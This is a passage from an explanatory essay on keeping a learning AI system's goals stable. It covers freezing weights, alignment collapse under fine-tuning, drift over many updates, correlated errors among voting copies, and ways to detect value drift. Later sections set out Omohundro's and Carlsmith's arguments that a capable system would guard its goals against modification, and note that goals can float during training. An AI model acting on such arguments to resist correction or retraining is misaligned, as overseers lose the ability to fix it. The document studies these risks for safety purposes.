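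However, the learning rule calculated its errors from the mouse's true position at every moment. Nobody has an equivalent record of what a goal-carrying part should output in each new situation. In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, Godin and Thivierge (2026) split the readjustment between two rules in their simulated networks. One rule tracks the few directions in which activity varies most and needs no teaching signal. The other learns a readout within those directions by comparing its output with a target. They show that the error stays bounded as long as the activity drifts slowly compared with how fast the first rule tracks it. So a system could do part of the readjustment unaided, but it would still need a target to determine what the output means.

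### Frozen units in artificial networks

An engineer can try to protect a frozen part from shifting inputs by cutting the connections that carry the shifts. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, did this with an image network that learned to classify everyday pictures and then house-number digits. In one comparison, Aguilar froze the 55 per cent of units that contributed most to the layers after them. With the connections from trainable units into frozen ones cut, the network still classified 43.8 per cent of the old pictures correctly, compared with 5.7 per cent with the connections left in place, even though the frozen weights were fixed in both cases.

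Isolation also has drawbacks. In a related test with 40 per cent of the units frozen and isolated, the network kept an accuracy of 18.5 per cent on the old pictures. Freezing nothing and training the whole network at a twentieth of the speed kept 32.6 per cent. Isolation did better only when the frozen share was large. At 70 per cent, it kept 57.3 per cent, and the network still learned the digits about as well. New units can build on an isolated part's output, but that part can't use anything the network learns later, so a goal stored there would be limited to the concepts it started with.

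In a transformer, the design behind most language models, this kind of isolation is hardly possible. Every layer takes its input from one shared stream of activity and adds its output back to it, so a change in an early layer reaches the frozen units in all the later ones. Aguilar taught the language model Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts and measured its old abilities by its lowest score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25 per cent. In the table, "attention" means the parts that pass information between words, and the feed-forward weights are most of the rest.

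| What stayed frozen | Old abilities | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.7% | – |
| Nothing | 26.3% | 98.8% |
| Attention | 35.6% | 99.0% |
| Attention and a random 35% of feed-forward weights | 42.6% | 99.4% |
| Attention and a chosen 35% of feed-forward weights | 50.2% | 99.0% |

Aguilar chose the weights in the last row by estimating how much a small change in each would disturb the activity after it. This policy freezes the weights that would do most to upset the others, whether or not they carry the old abilities themselves. It worked fairly well, but the model still lost 7.5 points although the frozen weights matched the originals bit for bit. (Aguilar used a fast learning rate to put the methods under strain, and slower training did less damage.)

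Aguilar also traced where the shifts came from when a core of units was frozen but attention was not. About half came from attention and about a quarter from feed-forward units that were still learning. Nearly all the rest came from the frozen units, whose outputs changed because their inputs did.

Another option is to leave the old weights alone and add new ones, but this can still do a lot of damage, depending on where the new weights go. Aguilar tried it when training a vision model to recognise objects from 3D point clouds. When each feed-forward layer was widened by 10 per cent and only the new units were trained, accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 72.8 to 72.5 per cent, and the model learned the new task nearly as well as with other methods. When Aguilar instead put the same number of new weights into small layers inserted after each feed-forward block, accuracy on ordinary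 images fell to 37.3 per cent.

### When the rest of the network outweighs the frozen part

A frozen part can also keep receiving the right inputs and giving the right output while the system stops acting on that output. In the two-unit network from earlier, the frozen first unit adds 2 to the network's output for an input of 1. If training moves a₂ from −0.5 to −1, the first unit still adds 2, but the second unit now adds −3, so the total becomes −1 and the robot avoids what it used to approach.

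Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found something similar in language models that had lost their refusals. They took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Up to 85.7 per cent of harmful requests then succeeded, depending on the model and the data.

The researchers took each layer's activity at the point where the answer begins, translated it into the words it made most likely, and compared the strongest refusal word with the strongest compliance word. In the original model, refusal grew stronger through the late layers and ended up stronger than compliance. In the fine-tuned model, refusal still grew stronger, but compliance rose earlier and reached a higher level. They also copied activity from each version of the model into the other and found that the final layer had the most influence over which word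 ended up stronger.

Guo and colleagues show that an internal signal can survive training but stop determining what the model does. They froze nothing, so their result doesn't show what happens around a frozen part. The finding would also help explain why freezing did so little for Wei and colleagues, who saw real protection only when they trained on ten examples and froze more than half of the neurons.

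Because the signal survives, repair is easy. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, and starting the model's answer with a refusal-like phrase halved the success rate of harmful requests without changing any weights. An operator who noticed the problem could probably reconnect a surviving goal in the same way, but the frozen part's hash would still match, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem.

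Freezing everything between the goal-carrying part and the output does not ensure that the part keeps its function if other parts can still add to the output. The designer would have to give the frozen part a veto that no other part can override. The frozen part would then be close to a separate fixed module, and its veto would still depend on inputs that can change.

### When sensitivity moves to other weights

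Engineers choose which weights to freeze by measuring which ones matter at the time. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this measurement gives false reassurance, because ordinary training curves towards the sensitive weights even when its first steps avoid them.

They define alignment loss as the drop in the log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses, averaged over those responses. Close to the original weights, it is roughly half the squared distance moved in each direction, multiplied by the sensitivity in that direction. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information, the same quantity that sets the stiffness of the springs in elastic weight consolidation. Their theorem has three conditions:

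- Sensitivity is concentrated. A few directions have a sensitivity of at least λ, and all the others together have almost none.
- Training starts out harmless. The gradient g of the training loss has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
- The path bends. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate of at least γ, after weighting by sensitivity.

If θ* stands for the original weights and t for training time, the movement of the weights early in training is

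θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) ∇g g + smaller terms

where ∇g describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Under the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. Under the third, the next term does contribute, so the weighted distance moved in those directions grows at least as fast as (γ/2)t². Alignment loss is half the square of that distance, or γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden collapse.

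Two toy cases, which are illustrations and not experiments, show what this means for freezing. Take a network with only two weights, x and y, both starting at zero:

training loss = −x − 0.2xy

alignment loss = 50y²

Gradient descent raises x at a rate of 1 + 0.2y and y at a rate of 0.2x. Because x starts at zero, y does not change at first, and an engineer who checked the first step would find nothing wrong. But x then grows roughly as t, which makes y grow as about 0.1t². The alignment loss is about 0.03 at t = 0.5, 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2.

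Freezing y solves this problem, because the alignment loss stays at zero while x goes on learning. So this kind of drift is an argument against checking only the first step, and if anything it supports a permanent freeze.

For the second case, freeze y at zero but let the alignment loss be

alignment loss = 50(y − 0.1x²)²

Moving x from 0 to 1 now gives a loss of 50 × 0.1² = 0.5, the same damage as before, although y hasn't moved. At the start, a small change in x has almost no effect on the alignment loss, so any measurement would have identified y as the only weight worth freezing. If y had been free to rise to 0.1 as x rose to 1, the loss could have stayed at zero. Freezing y causes the harm here because y had to change to preserve the good behaviour.

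### How far the theorem reaches

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, which is too strong. They assume that the original model already gives exactly the ideal responses, though an appendix shows that a weaker assumption about the region immediately around it is enough. They also treat training as a continuous descent of the training loss. The result holds only up to a time the theorem doesn't specify, so it can't support a forecast for a system that learns for years.

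The theorem also describes training with no protection. Keeping the sensitive directions frozen would block the drift the theorem predicts, as in the first toy case. The argument against freezing therefore depends on those directions rotating, as in the second toy case, and the paper treats this rotation mainly as a correction in an appendix.

The proof also has a gap, which appears when the training loss from the first toy case is combined with the alignment loss from the second and y is left free. All three conditions hold at the start, with the same values as in the first case, so the alignment loss should grow as about 0.5t⁴. But y rises at almost the same rate as 0.1x², so the two nearly cancel and the loss is only about 0.00005t⁸. At t = 1, that is 10,000 times smaller than predicted.

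The proof misses such cases because its formula for the loss has an error term that can be as large as t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error can exceed the effect. The appendix on turning directions requires the bending of the path to outweigh the turning, which would exclude this example, but the main result does not. The conditions do show that training drifts into directions that were sensitive at the start, but whether this drift does any damage depends on which directions are sensitive by then.

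The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, updating either all the weights or only the small set that LoRA adds. An automatic judge then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
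|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random general instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky advice about money | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Poor medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
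| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning made 26 of the 28 models more harmful, although the paper reports that it did so for all of them. The other two, both Llama models trained with LoRA, scored 1.10, essentially the same as the original.

To connect these scores with the theory, the team calculated an overlap score for each model, which is the total change in its weights, squared and weighted by the sensitivity measured before training. When all the weights were trainable, the bad financial and medical advice produced overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the harmless datasets scored much lower. The exception was the instructions selected to weaken safety, which had an overlap score similar to those of the harmless datasets.

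Under LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear relation to harmfulness, although harmfulness varied even more. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds strong new directions to the network, which makes the original measurement of sensitivity unreliable. If they are right, the score's failure is evidence that sensitivity changes, but they haven't tested this explanation.

They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They didn't measure how much the path bends, which takes too much computation in a large model, or check whether the loss grows as t⁴. Because the overlap score uses the finished weights, it can't distinguish a path that curved into the sensitive directions from one that headed there from the start.

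Other measurements give better evidence that fine-tuning changes which weights a behavior is most sensitive to. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive to one set of weights in the final layer, but less sensitive to the matching weights in the middle layers. For a test of science knowledge, sensitivity to the final-layer weights rose by a factor of only 1.2. An engineer who had measured the model before fine-tuning could easily have ranked those weights too low.

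Aguilar compared lists of the most important 35 per cent of feed-forward weights before and after 40 rounds of training. With the Fisher score, 64 to 71 per cent of the weights on the original list were still on the new one, depending on the model. With Aguilar's own score, about 86 per cent were. Chance would give 35 per cent, so most of the ranking survived this fairly short training, though a good part of it changed.

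### Recomputing the protection

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, built a system that measures sensitivity again as the model learns and moves the protection to match. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, then law, then programming. Before each subject, the system uses 500 stored examples of good responses to find the directions that matter most for safety, usually about eight in each layer. It then removes most or all of each update's movement along those directions. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to the stored examples. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and gives it extra safety training if the result has dropped by more than 5 per cent.

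The original model scored 91.4 on a combined measure of refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias. Ordinary training on all three subjects reduced this to 43.6, while SafeAnchor kept it at 85.2. When only the repeated measurements were removed from SafeAnchor, the score was 80.1, so moving the protection added about five points and most of the benefit came from the rest of the method.

That fits the team's measurements of the sensitive directions. From one subject to the next, the old and new directions had an average cosine of 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 means no change. Over all three subjects, it was 0.82. On this evidence, the directions turn slowly enough for an operator to follow.

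The model learned the new subjects almost as well as it did with ordinary training, averaging 61.4 compared with 62.7, up from 38.2 before any training. The procedure took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. It could restrict learning more over a longer life, because the system can't freely use the protected directions. The program limits their number by dropping directions that seem to have become less important, which keeps room for learning but risks discarding one that still matters. The team acknowledges that a long enough sequence of subjects might use up the room, though they saw no sign of this after five.

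Recomputing the list may not always be necessary. In Aguilar's longest runs, of 160 rounds, refreshing the Fisher list every 20 rounds raised one model's score on its old abilities by 4.1 points, to 44.1 per cent. A list made once with Aguilar's own scoring method did just as well, at 44.3 per cent. On a second model, refreshing the Fisher list gained only 1.3 points. Choosing the weights better at the start can apparently replace some later updates, at least over runs of this length.

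Every version of recomputing the list also loses part of the benefit of freezing. A weight that leaves the list can change again, so no block of weights keeps the same hash for the system's whole life. SafeAnchor keeps only its set of 500 examples fixed, so it protects a goal only in situations that resemble them. Preserving a goal by holding behaviour constant has the same limit.

The protection also did not stop the decline. When the team added finance and science as the fourth and fifth subjects, SafeAnchor's score fell from 85.2 to 83.4 and then to 81.6. Over the five subjects, it dropped about two points each time and showed no sign of levelling off.

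## Whether small changes in goals accumulate over long periods

If SafeAnchor's score kept falling by two points with each new subject, it would take another 19 subjects to reach the score that ordinary training fell to after three. A machine meant to run for centuries would learn far more subjects than that, so the size of each loss matters less than whether the losses add up, cancel out or level off.

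### How small shifts add up

A file that stores each bit three times has only two valid patterns per bit, 000 and 111, so prompt repair restores the exact original and errors don't accumulate. Learning has no equivalent set of valid patterns. The gradient step in the two-unit network moved w₁ from 1 to 1.0002, and both values are valid weights. If a step like that also shifts the goal slightly, the next step starts from the shifted goal.

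Suppose that each update has a probability p of shifting the goal. The chance of at least one shift in n updates is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each update to a system's weights has an independent one-in-a-million chance of shifting its goals, the chance of at least one shift in a million updates is 63 per cent. A system that updates once a minute makes a million updates in less than two years. If a thousand copies each make a thousand updates, the chance that at least one copy's goals shift is also 63 per cent. To keep the chance of any shift in a million updates below 1 per cent, the chance per update would have to be about one in 100 million. Showing by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance is that low would take about 300 million updates without a single shift.

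Shifts can also partly cancel. If each update moves the goal by one small unit in a random direction, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of updates. But if the updates also lean slightly in one direction, the lean adds a distance that grows in proportion to the number of updates. The table assumes a lean of a hundredth of a unit per update.

| Updates | Chance of at least one shift, if p is one in a million | Distance from random movement | Distance from the lean |
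|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 32 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Random movement can hide a small, consistent bias during the first thousand updates, but after a million, the bias can have moved the goal ten times as far as the random movement has. A short experiment can therefore easily miss the drift that matters most in the long run.

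Resets limit both the random movement and the lean. An operator who returns the system to its reference copy every 1,000 updates keeps it in the first row of the table indefinitely. A gentler method is to pull the system slightly back towards the reference copy at every update, which is roughly what a penalty on divergence does. If each pull removes a thousandth of the distance, the random movement levels off at about 22 units and the lean at 10, even after a trillion updates. This assumes that the pull acts on the goal itself, whereas a real penalty acts on the network's outputs for chosen inputs.

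The operator also has to compare each version with the original. If the operator tolerates a difference of 50 units, comparing each version only with the one before it would never raise an alarm, because a single update moves the goal by only about one unit. A comparison with the original would raise one within a few thousand updates.

### Measurements over longer runs

Real drift doesn't follow either curve neatly. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on mathematics or programming and tested 15 aspects of their behavior at several points during training. Some of the tests measure traits closer to goals than refusals are, such as whether a model accepts correction or prefers outcomes that give it more power, but they record the model's answers rather than its actions.

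Training on worked solutions moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, 28 moved up and 30 moved down, so scores did not tend to rise or fall overall. Some measures did move steadily. When one Qwen model trained on mathematics, its instruction-following score had fallen by 7.39 points at the first checkpoint and by 11.83 at the last. Other measures, including sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users against the evidence), got worse early and then partly recovered. The models' internal activity kept moving away from its starting point even when their behaviour recovered.

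Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers moved the scores by only 1.53 points on average. In two of the models, a penalty on divergence from the original model also reduced the average drift, from 4.68 points with no penalty to 2.29 with the strongest one. The penalty reduced improvements as well as damage, because it measures only distance from the original. Each result comes from a single course of training, so the study can't show whether the changes would accumulate over a hundred courses in a row.

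The longest series of changes comes from an experiment on text instead of weights. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. Across 54 runs, the prompts kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity. In one GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended, these values were still there after more than 100 versions, though their wording kept changing.

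That is mildly encouraging, but Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved. The weights also never changed, so the same network wrote every version and could pull the text back towards the same values each time, much as a reference copy would. Most runs were also short. The limit was 20 versions, and both Claude models ended every run themselves, Opus 4.5 usually after one to three versions.

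### Copies that learn the same wrong lesson

Forethought's remedy for random drift is a majority vote among many copies. Suppose that five copies each make the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong at once is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent

If all five copies have learned the same error, they are wrong on the same cases, so the vote fails 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single copy.

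Actual AI systems seem to be nearer the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes and five would have been worth about two. No number of such judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely ahead of its best member at 71.8, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11.

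*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that correlated errors leave a floor that no number of voters can get below. In its model, a hidden score decides whether each voter errs, and the scores of any two voters have a correlation of ρ. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where e is each voter's error rate and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. With e at 10 per cent and ρ at 0.5, the floor is 3.5 per cent, so a million such voters would do worse than five independent ones.

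Even that may be optimistic, because a vote cannot succeed when every voter is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 leading models all failed on the same 5.2 per cent of questions. A statistical model that allowed for correlation had predicted 2.3 per cent.

Those panels mixed models from different companies. Copies of one system probably share more errors, because they start with the same weights and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher error correlations between models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Hidden Clones* (2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about images. On 2.5 per cent of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it because models from one family had made the same mistakes.

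Copies that train on one another's writing may also pass on their drift. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told one model to love an animal, had it paraphrase unrelated text, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. It rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so an operator who read the training data would have found nothing to remove. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that this kind of hidden transmission comes from training with LoRA. If so, copies that update all their weights may be less exposed to it.

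A reset need not require a majority of testers. For testers who might themselves drift because of what they read, Forethought suggests that suspicion from just a few should be enough to reset both the testers and the system under test. Suppose each of five independent testers has a 60 per cent chance of missing a change of goal. A majority would miss it 68 per cent of the time, but all five would miss it only 8 per cent of the time. Acting on a single objection would also cause more false alarms. If each tester wrongly objects 5 per cent of the time, at least one of the five will do so in 23 per cent of cases.

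A tester started from the reference copy can also detect a change shared by all the working copies, but not a flaw that was already in the original.

### Telling drift from learning

A difference between a reference copy and an experienced system doesn't show which one is right. The survey of continual learning by Chen and colleagues points out that the target of alignment changes with people's ideas of desirable behaviour, and that people sometimes disagree about it. Its formula for continual alignment adds the error on current preferences to a penalty for departing from earlier aligned behaviour. Somebody has to choose the size of that penalty, and that choice determines how much change counts as drift.

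Forethought describes three signs that new information has changed a system's values and not just its knowledge. Suppose a system manages a nature reserve, and its founders told it to look after the wildlife and never sell any land.

The clearest sign that a system's goals have changed is that it contradicts something the original version stated explicitly. If the original version said never to sell a meadow and the system later decides to sell it, any reasonable person can see the conflict. But this test works only where the original values were explicit. If the system instead leases the meadow to a developer for 999 years, reasonable people could disagree about whether it has broken the rule.

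Another sign is that a less-informed copy of the system rejects its plan. The supervisors give the copy a short, accurate summary of the experienced system's plan and ask whether the plan breaks a rule that the copy never wanted broken. If the plan is to poison 3,000 rats on an island, the copy might well reject it. The copy might approve if an equally accurate summary adds that the rats are eating the eggs of a seabird that nests nowhere else. Forethought proposes having some limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the copy object. This should expose many bad plans, but a thorough search will also find such summaries for many good plans.

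The third sign is a verdict that depends on something the system considers irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. Ten fresh copies could read the same evidence about bringing wolves back to the reserve. If the five that read about overgrazing deer first are in favour and the five that read about lost sheep first are against, the order determined the verdict. The operator then knows that the verdict is unreliable, but not which answer fits the founders' values. Agreement among the copies is less informative, because a bias they all share would produce the same answer in any order.

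Forethought says that if the copies can't settle a dispute, a cautious institution could choose an option that is safe though not the best, and use weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the other copies. A supervisor with good enough tools for reading a network's internal activity might also notice that a system's goals had changed without reading the argument that changed them.

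### Whether a system would guard its own goals

So far, the operator has had to prevent drift, but Steve Omohundro argues that a capable system would do much of this unprompted. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) describes tendencies that he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers counteract them, including a tendency to protect its goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he gives the example of a system that loves books. By its present goals, it should refuse to be given the goal of burning them, because its future self would then work against everything it now wants. He also warns that a modification that subtly changes a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence, so he expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything.

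Omohundro allows for a few exceptions. A system might delete part of a goal if that part takes up a lot of storage and the system never expects to need it. It might also adopt a desire for revenge that would set back its other goals, and reveal that desire to deter attackers. A later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that a system might accept a changed goal when the alternative is worse. For example, a defeated military system might keep only some of its goals to avoid destruction.

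Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a command for replacing its goal with one that always gives a perfect score. The agent should use the command if it judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, but if it judges by its current goal, it will leave the command alone because it foresees that it would stop trying to win at chess. They prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for agents that foresee the effects of a modification and judge them by their current goals.

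Some philosophers doubt that rationality alone requires even this. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because by the time it fails to pursue the goal, it no longer has it. In an online debate about the paper, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says she acts irrationally on the first day if she doesn't press it, since she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent one. That seems right for an agent that judges the future by its current goal, which is also the condition in the theorem. Whether a particular AI system works that way depends on how its developers built and trained it.

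For a system that learns, the more serious gap is that the theorem covers only deliberate changes. Everitt and colleagues state that ordinary learning algorithms don't count as self-modifying in their framework, even though the actions they choose change with experience. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Each training step slightly changes billions of a network's weights, and even a network that tried to preserve its goals would need a way to tell which of those changes affected them.

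The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, let each choice fall short of the best one by up to ε. Their agent also discounts the future, so that a reward one step later is worth only γ times as much now. A distant loss then looks small when the agent makes its choice, and a tiny mistake by today's reckoning can be a large one when the time comes. After t steps in which the agent could modify itself, the most it can have lost is

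min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent can lose at most 100 units of value. The possible loss doubles about every 69 steps and reaches this maximum after about 920. If the agent cares less about the future, the maximum is smaller and is reached sooner. With γ = 0.9, the possible loss reaches its maximum of 10 units in about 67 steps.

An agent that chooses perfectly but starts with a slightly wrong goal does much better. It can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2 units out of 100 in the first example, and the loss doesn't grow with time because the agent preserves its goal. Slightly wrong beliefs don't cause a growing loss either, but their worst-case loss is 99.5 units from the beginning. These are all worst cases for an agent that can rewrite itself freely and that nobody corrects, and Tětek and colleagues don't suggest that every such agent would do so badly.

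Training might change a system's goal even if the system tried hard to keep it. Forethought observes that people's values shift with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such shifts helped their ancestors. It sees less reason for training to change the goal of a system that already pursues almost exactly what the training rewards.

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a case where the two differ. An altruist agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away afterwards. While he works, a machine adjusts his brain to reinforce whatever led to good stacking. He might hope to protect his altruism by stacking as well as he can, so that the machine has nothing to correct except his skill. Carlsmith thinks he would more likely come to love good brickwork and be revolted by bad brickwork, because values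 and skills aren't neatly separate. In the terms of the earlier table, this pressure on his values is a lean, and it acts on every update.

Carlsmith also describes goals changing more randomly. If many different goals would lead a system to behave equally well in training, training doesn't keep the system on any one of them, and the content of the goal can "float around". A system that wanted to make paperclips might end up wanting to make staples without its training performance ever changing.

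Preserving an agent's goals would be good only if the goals were right. Menon and colleagues point out that agents currently cannot hold a goal over long periods, which limits the harm they could do through deception.

### How far error correction reaches

Some people who expect AI systems to guard their goals imagine a system with the right goals designing a successor with enough error correction to keep its copies uncorrupted until the end of the universe. Critics who think long-term control of AI may be impossible reply that error correction can't work that well.

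They argue that each layer of a computer system needs its own kind of correction, and that it is harder to say what counts as an error at higher layers. Spare copies fix a flipped bit, and checksums catch a message garbled over a network. Neither helps against a malicious program that arrives intact, so engineers add software that recognises known viruses. That software does nothing about a neural network with a harmful habit hidden in its weights.

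That much is persuasive, and Forethought concedes the same limit. The critics' larger claim is that no system could track all the effects of its own parts. They argue that monitoring a part takes more machinery than the part itself, and that small effects may spread into the world and grow before the monitor has finished. This is a reasonable objection to promises to control every consequence of an AI system, but preserving a goal requires less than that. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees without tracking the movement of the air, because it corrects any error that builds up, whatever its source.

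A thermostat contains a thermometer, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for goals. The nearest substitute is to compare a system's behaviour with a reference copy's, which is known to miss some changes. For some kinds of network, an adversary who controls the supposedly random numbers used at the start of training can plant a hidden behaviour that no feasible search will reveal by finding an input on which the network differs from a clean copy. Ordinary learning has no adversary hiding its changes, so accidental drift should usually be easier to find, provided that someone compares the two systems on the kinds of decision where drift matters.
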